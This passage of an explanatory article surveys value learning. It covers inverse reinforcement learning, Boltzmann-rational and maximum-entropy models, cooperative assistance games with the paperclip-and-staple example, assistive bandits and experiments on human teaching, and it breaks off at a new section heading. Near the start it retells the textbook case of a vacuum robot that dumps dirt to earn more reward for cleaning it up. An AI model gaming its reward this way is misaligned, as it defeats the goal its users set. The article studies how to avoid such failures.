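# Value learning from people who know they are being learned from

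## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about people?

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to have machines learn what people want, so that nobody has to write it all down beforehand. Written goals easily go wrong. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, an old textbook example that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) retell in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, avoids the need for a written list by having a machine watch what a person does and infer the goals that would explain it.

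People often know that a machine is learning from them. They may then slow down, exaggerate a step or skip a part they think the machine has already learned. Classical IRL does not account for these changes in behavior.

### Reward, policy and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each moment the world is in some *state*, and the agent picks an *action*, which leads, possibly with some randomness, to the next state. For a driver, the state might be the car's current junction and the actions the available turnings. A *reward function* R assigns a number to what happens, so that lost minutes and burnt fuel count as negative reward. A *policy* π is a rule that gives, for every state, either an action or a probability for each action.

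Good choices often pay off late, so the quantity that matters is *value*, the total reward an agent can expect from here on. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes distant rewards count for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots \mid s, \pi\right]$$

Here R₀ is the reward now, R₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The related quantity Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally from then on. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q\*.

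Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function R and looks for a good policy π. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function behind given optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to model how humans and animals learn, and to build a machine that behaves successfully in some domain, as quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

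For the second use, a machine could copy the person's behavior without inferring a reward. The usual argument for inferring the reward is that it still applies when circumstances change. If a bridge closes, a machine that has only copied a driver's turns has no route to follow, whereas one that has learned how much the driver minds tolls and traffic lights can plan a new route.

Suppose reward depends only on the state, and the person takes action a₁ in state s. Then a₁ is optimal there exactly when no other action leads to anything better on average:

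$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1)\,V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V^{\pi}(s') \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Ng and Russell's method uses this condition, which Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive from the definition of Q. Any reward function that satisfies it in every state is a candidate explanation. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. To choose among the candidates, they used the heuristic of preferring a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

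The heuristic picks an answer, but people can have several reasons for doing the same thing, and their behaviour may not show which one is right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for the standard models of behaviour, this ambiguity does no harm as long as the machine uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. In a new environment, that is not guaranteed. This is a problem because the argument for learning a reward was that it would carry over to new environments.

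### Allowing for mistakes

Real people take wrong turnings. If a machine insists on perfect optimality, a single slip is enough to rule out the person's true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the strict condition with a probability. The better an action is under R, the likelier the person is to take it:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a;R)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a';R)\right)}$$

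This is the *Boltzmann-rational* model. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person comes ever closer to always picking the best action. (The notation varies between papers. Ramachandran and Amir write α for β, and some others divide by a parameter λ, so that a large λ means *more* noise.)

The machine starts with a prior, P(R), which spreads its belief over the possible reward functions before it has seen anything. After watching the person take actions a₁ to a_k in states s₁ to s_k, it updates by Bayes' rule:

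$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

The output is a probability distribution over reward functions. If three reward functions explain the behaviour equally well and the prior favours none of them, all three end up equally probable.

A small case shows the machinery at work. Someone in a kitchen wants either tea or coffee, and the machine gives each goal a prior probability of one half. Reaching for the left cupboard has value 2 if the goal is tea and 1 if it is coffee; for the right cupboard the values are the other way round. The person reaches left. With β = 1, the probability of that reach is

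$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{tea}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} \approx 0.73, \qquad P(\text{left} \mid \text{coffee}) = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{2}} \approx 0.27$$

The priors are equal and cancel, which leaves the machine 73% confident in tea. With β = 5 the same calculation gives 99.3%.

So the same reach can support either a mild suspicion or near certainty, depending on what the machine assumes about the person. If the person really behaves like β = 1 and the machine assumes β = 5, the machine will assign 99.3% probability to its conclusion after each such reach but be wrong about 27% of the time.

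Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the noise somewhere else. They describe a path ζ by its features f, for example how many miles of motorway it contains and how many hard left turns, and give each feature a weight in the vector θ. Many distributions over paths would reproduce the average features of the observed trips. They choose the one that commits itself to nothing further, which is what maximising entropy means here. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is

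$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^{\top} f_{\zeta})}{Z(\theta)}$$

with Z(θ) there to make the probabilities add up to one. This looks like the Boltzmann formula but applies to whole paths. Take three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. In the action-by-action model a driver at A faces two equally good turnings and takes each half the time, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. In the path model all three get a third.

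Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the path model's most likely route matched the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance on average. The figure was 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. Both ways of learning a reward clearly did better than predicting the fastest route, and the choice between them made a much smaller difference.

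It is less clear what the noise represents. β seems to measure human error, but *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) models drivers as always taking their best route and looking erratic only because the observer can't see everything they care about. Maximum-entropy IRL is a special case of this model.

According to Skalse and Abate, most current IRL algorithms treat the person as optimal, as Boltzmann-rational or as maximising a form of entropy. None of these describes people accurately. For example, people discount the future in ways the standard models leave out. A mismatch between the machine's model of the person and the person's real behaviour is called *misspecification*. Some kinds are tolerable, but Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error about the discount factor can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

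### Four assumptions that travel together

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the person in classical IRL as acting optimally "in isolation as if no robot exists". This phrase combines two claims about the person, and the classical set-up adds two more. Some of these claims can easily hold when others don't.

The first assumption is that the person acts nearly optimally. The parameter β relaxes this assumption, which has had by far the most attention.

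Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the person ignores any observer, choosing actions as if no learner existed. This is the **isolation assumption**. It is built into Q\*, which adds up only the rewards of the task and leaves out what a watching machine will conclude from the action and do as a result. Changing β doesn't affect this, because β only sets how reliably the person chooses the action with the highest total.

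Inverse reinforcement learning separately assumes a passive observer, a machine that watches but does not ask, help or get in the way. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' coffee-making example, both sides depart from their assumed roles. The person explains the steps and shows where the spare supplies are, while the robot asks about the button with the steam symbol. But either can do so without the other. A cook filming a lesson thinks about the audience throughout, though the camera is passive. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) drops the passive observer by directing a demonstrator's attention to features of the task that earlier demonstrations left unclear. It then gives the later demonstrations a different set of β values from the earlier ones, which allows for a more attentive demonstrator but does not model one who chooses a movement for what the robot will infer from it.

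Last, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person has a fixed reward and knows what it is. Someone trying out three routes to a new job may be acting sensibly and unobserved, but the route they take on Tuesday is weak evidence of which one they will come to prefer. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude this sort of exploring. They also require a stationary policy, meaning that how the person chooses does not change with time or with earlier events. This requirement only partly covers the isolation assumption. It excludes a teacher who repeats a step because the pupil fumbled it, but a teacher who follows the same lesson plan every time could satisfy it.

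### A rational person can break isolation

An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows that people who are neither confused nor careless can also violate the isolation assumption, so β can't account for every violation. A person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A machine observes the choice, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each for the same person. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with a uniform prior over values between 0 and 1.

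If θ is 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples. A person who ignores the machine makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. A machine running classical IRL infers that θ is below 0.5, plans for the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this person.

If the person instead makes one of each, the machine infers that θ = 0.5, since someone acting in isolation would do this only at that value. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1.

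The only change is that this person counts the machine's batch as well as their own. They still know their reward, it stays fixed, and the machine watches in silence while they work, but they choose better than the person who made two staples. The machine's belief is still slightly off, at 0.5 when the true value is 0.49, but the error is much smaller than before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build on cases like this one to recast value learning as an assistance game, in which person and machine share one reward that only the person knows.

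Lowering β does not repair the damage either. It makes odd-looking actions less surprising, but the Boltzmann model still assigns equal probability to two actions of equal value, even if one is much more informative to an observer. A person who wants the machine to learn will favour the more informative one. A lower β also weakens the machine's update from every action, including those the person chose in order to inform it.

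### When is isolation a fair assumption?

The assumption that people don't adjust their behaviour for the learner seems fine for a great deal of recorded behaviour. Drivers filmed by a motorway camera, for example, have no idea that anyone will fit a reward function to their lane changes, so they can hardly be adjusting them to influence the result. The other assumptions can still fail, since these drivers may be tired, lost, or undecided about where they are going.

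The assumption holds when people don't know they are being learned from, but it probably can hold even when they do. A taxi driver with a passenger has little reason to choose a street for the sake of a route-prediction program, even one the driver has heard about. The assumption seems to depend on whether the person cares what is learned and can influence it. It looks doubtful for a driver whose employer will use the GPS traces to set next year's routes.

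The assumption that people act only to do the task well looks weakest in a setting roboticists have relied on heavily, where a person demonstrates a task so that a robot can learn it. *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, compares cooking a chicken for dinner with cooking one in front of somebody who has never handled raw meat. The first cook is efficient and keeps the other food clean. The second might make a display of washing their hands, so that the novice sees that it matters. A learner that takes the display for ordinary cooking misunderstands the reason for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect practised users of such systems to behave like the second cook, giving demonstrations that help the robot learn fast instead of ones that do the task best.

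## Why is value learning called a two-agent problem?

People who demonstrate a task to a robot usually have a stake in what it learns, because the robot will later do the task for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a formal model based on that stake. A year later, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) stated the general claim that matching a machine's objectives to a person's is "fundamentally a multi-agent problem". On this view, the person not only provides data but also makes decisions, some of which concern the machine.

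### The argument

Both papers rely on three premises:

1. Only the person knows the objective, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does.
2. The person gains if the machine infers it correctly, because the machine will act on its conclusions.
3. The person can anticipate, at least roughly, what the machine will conclude from an action.

If all three hold, a sensible person takes the machine's beliefs into account when choosing what to do. This matters for the likelihood, the formula that tells the machine how probable an action would be if the person had a given reward function. Write θ for whatever distinguishes one possible reward function from another, and b for the machine's current belief, a probability distribution over the values of θ. Classical IRL uses P(a | s, θ). If the argument is right, the machine needs this instead:

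$$P(a \mid s, b, \theta)$$

Suppose somebody wants soup. If their kitchen robot is already filling a pot, they can slice the bread. If the robot is reaching for the salad bowl, they need to do something that only makes sense if they want soup. Their goal is the same in both cases, but they act differently because the robot's beliefs differ. A likelihood that leaves out the robot's belief b assigns the same probabilities to the person's actions in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

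The premises can all fail. A taxi driver who doesn't care what a route-prediction program learns gains nothing by teaching it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) disputes the idea that the person has an objective to know. It draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. A machine that is unsure which utility function somebody has still assumes that they have one. This is a fair objection to the mathematics, since every formula in the model contains θ, but it is a weaker objection to the claim about how people behave. Someone who can't rank honesty and kindness on a common scale may still want a machine to avoid cruelty, and may still act in a way that communicates this.

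The argument needs only a weak form of the premise about anticipation. The strongest form leads to an infinite regress, which Fisac and colleagues describe: the robot has a belief about the person's goal, the person needs a belief about that belief, the robot needs a belief about the person's belief, and so on. In the weak form, a cook just has to guess that a novice will notice the hand-washing. Experiments on real demonstrators can show how often people manage even that.

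### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the argument into a game with two players. Its ingredients are:

- S, the possible states of the world, which both players can see.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and both actions.
- Θ, the possible values of θ, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward for each combination of state and actions under each θ.
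- P₀, the probabilities from which chance draws the starting state and θ.
- γ, the discount factor.

Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ, which stays the same throughout. At every step the players look at the state, choose their actions and see what the other one did. Both then receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair is the one that maximises

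$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The machine's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. This avoids a problem with the simplest way to use IRL, in which the machine infers a person's reward function and adopts it as its own. A robot that did this after watching people drink coffee would want coffee for itself.

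Principal–agent models in economics deal with a similar-looking problem, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee with their own goals. But the machine in an assistance game has no goals that compete with the person's, so all the difficulty comes from its uncertainty about θ.

The game contains no reward for teaching. The incentive comes from the future. Suppose the machine follows some policy based on the state and its belief b. Then the value to the person of taking action a is

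$$Q(s, b, a; \theta) = R(s, a, a^R; \theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s', b'; \theta)\right]$$

Here b′ is the machine's belief after seeing a. In classical IRL, the second term contains only the next state s′. In this setting, the person can also raise that term by improving b′, because a better-informed machine makes better choices later. Sometimes the improvement is worth accepting a worse result now.

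In an assistance game, people also limit how much they teach. They stop when a lesson would lose more reward than it gains, or when the machine would do the same thing whatever it learned. Researchers who study optimal teaching instead treat fast learning as the goal and look for the examples that achieve it.

The same action can lead to different beliefs b′ depending on what else the person might have done. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the machine's update depends on the person's entire policy, which determines how likely each action is under each θ. If someone makes a mixed pair of office supplies only when θ is exactly 0.5, the machine can infer θ from the pair, but if they make it whenever θ is near 0.5, the machine can infer only that θ is in that range.

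### Paperclips and staples, worked through

In the office-supplies game, as before, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, but does better by making one paperclip and one staple than by making two staples. Hadfield-Menell (2021) writes out the proof for every value of θ in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*.

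It is easiest to begin with the machine's batch. No more information will arrive by then, so the machine should choose the batch with the highest expected reward. For p paperclips and q staples, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta p + (1-\theta) q] = \bar\theta p + (1-\bar\theta) q$$

where θ̄ is the average θ under the machine's belief. Nothing else about the belief matters. Ninety staples beat 50 of each when 90(1 − θ̄) is more than 50, which means when θ̄ is below 4/9. Ninety paperclips win when θ̄ is above 5/9. In between, the machine should make 50 of each.

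Now suppose that the machine uses classical IRL. Its average is then 0.25 after two staples, 0.5 after a mixed pair and 0.75 after two paperclips. A person who knows this is really choosing between three totals:

| The person makes | The machine then makes | Total worth to the person |
|---|---|---|
| two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| one of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

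One of each is the best choice when 51 is at least as much as either alternative:

$$92(1-\theta) \le 51 \;\text{ and }\; 92\theta \le 51 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \tfrac{41}{92} \le \theta \le \tfrac{51}{92}$$

That is roughly from 0.446 to 0.554, instead of the single value 0.5 for an isolated expert.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the result in terms of best responses. A best response, br(π), is the policy that does best against a fixed policy π of the other player. With π^E for the isolated expert's policy, they prove that there are games in which

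$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E$$

Classical inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is br(π^E), the machine's best response to an expert who acts as if alone. But once the machine responds this way, the person's best response is to act differently from how they would alone.

If the machine learns of the person's new policy, it can infer from two staples that θ is below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, and from a mixed pair that θ still averages 0.5. The best batches for those averages are the same as before, so neither player in this game has a reason to change policy again.

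This also means that the IRL machine makes the right batch even when its inference about the person is wrong. It infers from a mixed pair that θ is exactly 0.5, when the pair only shows that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. So the proof gives the person a reason to depart from what IRL assumes, but in this example the machine does no worse by keeping that assumption.

The gain is also small. An isolated expert and an IRL machine earn 69 on average over all values of θ, and teaching adds about 0.27, or 0.4%, because most people in this game have preferences strong enough that two of a kind is the right choice anyway. In the 11% of cases near the middle, the gain can reach almost 5. One example is enough to prove the theorem, which is only that games like this exist.

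A small change to the game shows why b belongs in the likelihood. Suppose the machine already knows θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Two staples now lower its average estimate of θ only to 0.45, and two paperclips raise it only to 0.55. Both values are in the range where the machine makes 50 of each, so it will do that whatever the person does. The person with θ = 0.49 therefore has nothing to gain from teaching and makes two staples, for an extra 0.02. Their preferences and three options are the same as before, but they choose differently because the machine started with a different belief.

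### How much can teaching be worth?

A demonstrator can teach little with only two items. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task on a grid, where a demonstrator steers a robot for the first half of the time. The robot then restarts from a random position and navigates on its own. How good or bad each place on the map is depends on 3 or 10 features. Both players know where the features are centred, but only the demonstrator knows their weights, which lie between −1 and 1. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, the path-based method of Ziebart and colleagues.

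The researchers compared two simulated demonstrators. The expert simply collects as much reward as possible. The teacher chooses a route τ by the rule

$$\tau^H = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

Here φ(τ) lists how much of each feature the route contains, so the first term is the reward the route earns. φ_θ lists the amounts the robot would expect, on average, from someone with preferences θ. The second term penalises routes that would mislead the robot, and η sets how much reward the teacher will give up for clarity. The formula approximates the teacher's best response, which would take too long to compute exactly.

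On one map with two good areas, the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, and the robot learns little about the other. The teacher visits both. The researchers repeated the comparison for 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, with these average results, where lower is better:

| | Expert, 3 features | Teacher, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Teacher, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
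| Regret (reward lost through wrong inferences) | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Gap between predicted routes (KL divergence) | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between inferred and true rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Regret fell by 98% with 3 features and by 73% with 10, a far bigger effect than in the office-supplies game. Oddly, with 10 features (the last row), the robot behaved much better after a lesson than after an expert demonstration, even though its estimate of the rewards was hardly more accurate. Presumably the teacher conveyed the parts of the reward that determine where to go and left the rest vague.

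These demonstrators were programs with access to the robot's learning method, so unlike a person at the controls, they knew which features it would count and what it would expect to see. The figures suggest how much skilled teaching could help, but they don't measure how well people teach.

A follow-up experiment varied β, which here sets how accurate the robot expects the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value of β.

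At β = 0, the robot learns nothing from any route. At a very large β, it expects the single best route, and many different reward functions share a best route. For example, going to the best area and staying there may be the best route whether the second-best area is worth half as much or nine tenths as much. A robot that expects some wandering expects more of it towards places that are nearly as good as the best one, so a teacher can convey how good the second area is by spending time there.

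The simulated teacher made no random mistakes, so if β were only an estimate of human error, a very large value should have worked best. β also seems to determine how much a demonstrator can express, so the value that describes a good teacher most accurately may not be the best one for the robot to use.

### One planner for two players

One could object that the problem needs only one agent, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game reduces to a single-agent planning problem.

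Planning for two players with private information is usually very hard. Each player must track what the other may have seen and what the other believes about them, and general methods take doubly exponential time. An assistance game is easier because only θ is private. The person learns θ at the start, and both players observe everything that happens afterward.

The proof uses an idea from Nayyar and colleagues (2013), an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step the coordinator tells the machine what to do and gives the person a list with one action for each possible θ. The person takes the action listed for their own θ. The coordinator wrote the list, so it knows which values of θ lead to the action it sees, and it updates the belief b by Bayes' rule.

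The coordinator's task is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard planning problem for one agent that can't see the whole state. The number of hidden states is |S| × |Θ|, so a game with 100 world states and 5 reward functions has 500. Because the task is a POMDP, some best pair of policies uses only the current state and the machine's belief, plus θ for the person, so neither player has to remember the rest of the history.

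The reduction leaves the coordinator with many possible lists. With 3 actions and 10 values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, lists, and the coordinator has to pair each one with each of the machine's actions. POMDPs are hard to solve even without this many choices.

The more basic problem is that nobody gives the person a strategy to follow. The reduction finds the best the two players could do if they agreed on a complete strategy before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves call programming both players this way infeasible in reality, and Fisac and colleagues consider both rationality and prior coordination nontrivial assumptions about people.

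An example in Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows what can happen without an agreement. A person guides a robot across a map of grass, dirt and a target, with no lava. Half of all people like lava and half dislike it just as much, but they agree on everything else. Later the robot has to choose between a region with lava and a region without. If the first map has two equally good routes, one on the left and one on the right, and people pick between them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. Since the robot ignores the route, people have no reason to choose it carefully. Each side is doing its best given what the other does, but the robot still goes to the wrong region half the time.

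They could do better with a code. If people who like lava go left and people who dislike it go right, the robot can always choose correctly, and the person loses nothing by signaling because the routes are equally good. The opposite code works just as well, but if the person uses one code and the robot assumes the other, the robot chooses wrongly every time. Solving the POMDP can produce either code, and the solution does not indicate which one a particular person will use.

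Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study whether the two players can find a code by practice in a repeated game. In each round, the person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds. The researchers give a learning method for each player. Over many rounds, the average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

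Prior agreement still speeds up learning. Without it, the shortfall from the 63% mark over T rounds grows roughly like T^(3/4). With a shared codebook that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant, it grows like √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 1,000 without the codebook and 100 with it.

The result answers part of the objection, since the players don't have to settle a whole strategy beforehand, but two conditions make it hard to apply to people. First, the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas the machine's policy in the 2016 game depends only on states and actions. Second, the person must follow a set procedure of repeatedly working out a joint plan for both players, carrying out their own half and changing the plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up, which people seem unlikely to do while cooking.

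### Does the person have to be a player?

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern and colleagues, 2014) had already described an assistant that helps someone with a hidden goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this model as a special case of their own. One important difference is that in the earlier model the person is part of the environment. The person behaves according to a rule, and the assistant plans around it.

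This alternative might be enough for a machine that never changes. An engineer could let the rule depend on the machine's belief b as well as on the person's goal, and fit it to records of people working with the machine. If those people teach the machine, the rule will include their teaching.

A rule fitted to a person's behaviour can fail when the machine changes. Suppose the machine in the office-supplies game could make only 40 of each item instead of 50. Even for someone with θ = 0.5, 90 of one kind is worth 45 and a mixed batch only 40, so the machine never makes a mixed batch. The person with θ = 0.49 then has no reason to ask for one, and makes two staples. If an engineer fits a rule to this behaviour and later upgrades the machine to 50 of each, the same person will switch to a mixed pair, contrary to the rule. Treating the person as a player lets the engineer predict the switch,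 because the model includes the reason for their choice.

Hadfield-Menell's thesis points out that, in general, the person's policy can depend on the machine's. It calls the fixed model of the person useful but "wrong in potentially meaningful ways". How much this matters probably depends on how often the machine changes and whether its users notice.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that a system instead learn the reward from stored data before any agent acts on that reward. Their main complaint is that current methods learn the reward and the agent's behaviour together, which makes it hard for engineers to inspect, correct or reuse what the system has learned about safety. The proposed system would give high scores to states that resemble the expert data, and low scores to negative examples where they are available. This would produce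 a separate reward model that people can check and edit.

That could be useful, but it doesn't make the isolation assumption true. The system learns without interacting with anyone, but the experts may still have had an audience in mind when they produced the data. The drivers in the motorway footage probably didn't, but the teachers in a collection of cookery lessons did.

People who know about the learner may also be involved later, when the reward model is reviewed. Malomgré and Simoens propose that experts review the model, flag its flaws and suggest corrections, possibly with help from cooperative IRL agents. An expert who flags a flaw knows that this will change the reward. The system also extends each flag to similar cases, so the expert has a reason to consider how far it will spread. The proposal so far has only a toy illustration and no results on how such reviewers would behave.

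### Does the best person make the best partner?

The discussion so far assumes that the person knows θ, but people often have to try things to find out whether they like them. In a small example from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, a person has either tea or coffee at breakfast each day and enjoys only one of them. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and making the drink themselves subtracts 0.1.

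If the person already knows which drink they like, a robot should watch them for one day and make the same drink from then on. If they don't know, their first choice is a guess, and a robot that copies it gets them an average reward of 0.5 a day, less than the 0.9 they could get without help. The robot should instead make a drink on the first day, so that the person finds out what they like, and let them choose on the second. After that it can serve the right drink every day, for a daily reward of 1.

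In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a larger version of this problem, which the thesis takes up again. A *multi-armed bandit* is a set of options, called arms, with unknown odds of giving a reward. In their simulations, the bandit had four arms, and each pull gave a reward of 1 or 0. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggested an arm and the machine decided which to pull. The person saw the reward, but the machine saw only the suggestions.

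A machine can do better with a person who is worse at bandits. Chan and colleagues showed this with a crude strategy called *win-stay-lose-shift*, in which the person suggests the same arm again if it just gave a reward and otherwise suggests another at random. A person using this strategy alone never settles on the best arm, however long they play. With a machine trained to help them, their regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy a person used alone.

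Each suggestion reveals whether the last pull paid. After the machine pulls arm 3, the person suggests arm 3 again if it paid and a different arm if it didn't. The machine can therefore reconstruct the full record of payments and use it to play any strategy, including the best possible one.

Chan and colleagues also showed that if the machine picks a wrong arm with probability at most f, the suggestions so far must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which of the N arms is best. For four arms and a 10% error rate, this comes to 0.8 bits. In the simulations, strategies whose first five suggestions revealed more about the best arm tended to have lower regret when the machine helped (correlation −0.82). Less random strategies were generally easier to help.

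The machine has to know that the person is still learning. Chan and colleagues compared machines trained on the person's actual strategy with machines trained to expect an expert who already knows the best arm and occasionally slips. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help:

| The person's strategy | Machine expects this strategy | Machine expects an expert |
|---|---|---|
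| Usually pick the arm with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (pick each arm as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favour arms that might be very good) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to the best possible play) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five learners fared worse when the machine expected an expert. A separate test measured what a machine could infer about the odds from five choices. For three of the five strategies, a machine that mistook the learner for an expert ended up with a worse estimate than it had before watching. The Gittins player's loss in the middle column occurred because the training method was approximate and this player's choices left almost no room for improvement.

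The simulated people were all simple programs, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and real people may not follow any of the five strategies. But the simulations do show that being better at a task doesn't always make someone more useful to a learner.

Win-stay-lose-shift has the same weakness as the lava code. A person could do the reverse, switching after a win and staying after a loss, and reveal exactly as much. A machine that expects the usual version would then mistake every win for a loss, and according to the thesis, such a mismatch can lead the pair to the worst possible result. This can happen because the person's suggestions have no consequences of their own. When the researchers had the two players take turns pulling arms, the person's choices did have consequences. Win-stay-lose-shift became less attractive, but so did its reverse, since someone who abandons an arm each time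 it pays will lose money. That gives both players a reason to settle on the same reading.

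## Do people act differently when a learner is watching?

If people choose actions based partly on what a learner will infer from them, their behaviour should change when they have something to teach. Psychologists have tested this in experiments where people pick examples, demonstrate tasks or give praise. In most of them, participants pictured the learner as a person or a dog, not a machine.

### Choosing examples

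Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, modelled a teacher who knows a concept h and picks examples d of it for a learner. The more strongly the examples would make the learner believe in h, the likelier the teacher is to pick them:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \;\propto\; P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among true examples, and at very large α the teacher always picks the best ones. Shafto and his co-authors set α to 1 throughout, so they did not tune it to fit people's choices. The learner, in turn, knows that the examples come from a teacher:

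$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \;\propto\; P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Each formula contains the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what a learner would conclude and what a teacher would then pick, and repeat these two steps until nothing changes.

For example, suppose a pet can safely eat either apples only or both apples and pears, and the learner thinks the two equally likely. The owner names one safe fruit. If owners picked safe fruits at random, hearing "apple" would make the learner 67% confident in apples only. A teacher who anticipates this, and knows that both fruits are safe, names the pear three times out of four, because hearing "pear" tells the learner that both are safe. A learner who expects such a teacher becomes 80% confident in apples only after hearing "apple". If the teacher and learner keep anticipating each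 other, this confidence rises to 86%, then 89%, and approaches certainty. Shafto and colleagues point out that people may reach the same answer without consciously going through these rounds.

They tested the model with three kinds of concept. In the first experiment, 18 students saw rectangles on a screen and marked points inside or outside them to help a learner guess where each rectangle was. The model predicts that students will mark points in opposite corners, since a learner who expects this can draw the rectangle from two points. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points students placed inside the rectangles were in corners, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking. Of the points they placed outside, 97% were close to the edge.

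In the second, 28 students looked at 27 cards, each showing a line, and chose three to teach somebody how long the lines tended to be. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line. Three cards drawn at random would most often all be medium.

The third experiment used sets of three variables, with arrows showing which ones caused which. Thirty students chose two variables to switch on so that a learner who couldn't see the arrows could work out where they pointed. If two variables cause a third, for instance, it helps most to switch on each cause in turn. Across three arrangements of arrows, the model's predictions correlated with the students' choices at 0.94 to 0.97.

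Other participants played the learner, and they generally drew stronger conclusions when they believed a teacher had picked the examples. In the experiment with lines, 84 people judged which new lengths belonged to the same category. They accepted a narrower range if the researchers had told them a teacher chose the cards, whether or not this was true. But people were less reliable as learners than as teachers. When an unlikely event made the causal evidence misleading, learners drew the predicted conclusions only if they had taught other examples first.

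These are good results for the model, but the teaching was easy in one respect, because clicking on a corner takes no more effort than clicking in the middle. A person who demonstrates a task for a robot also has to get the task done, and the way that is clearest to the robot may not be the best way to do it.

### Showing a task and doing it

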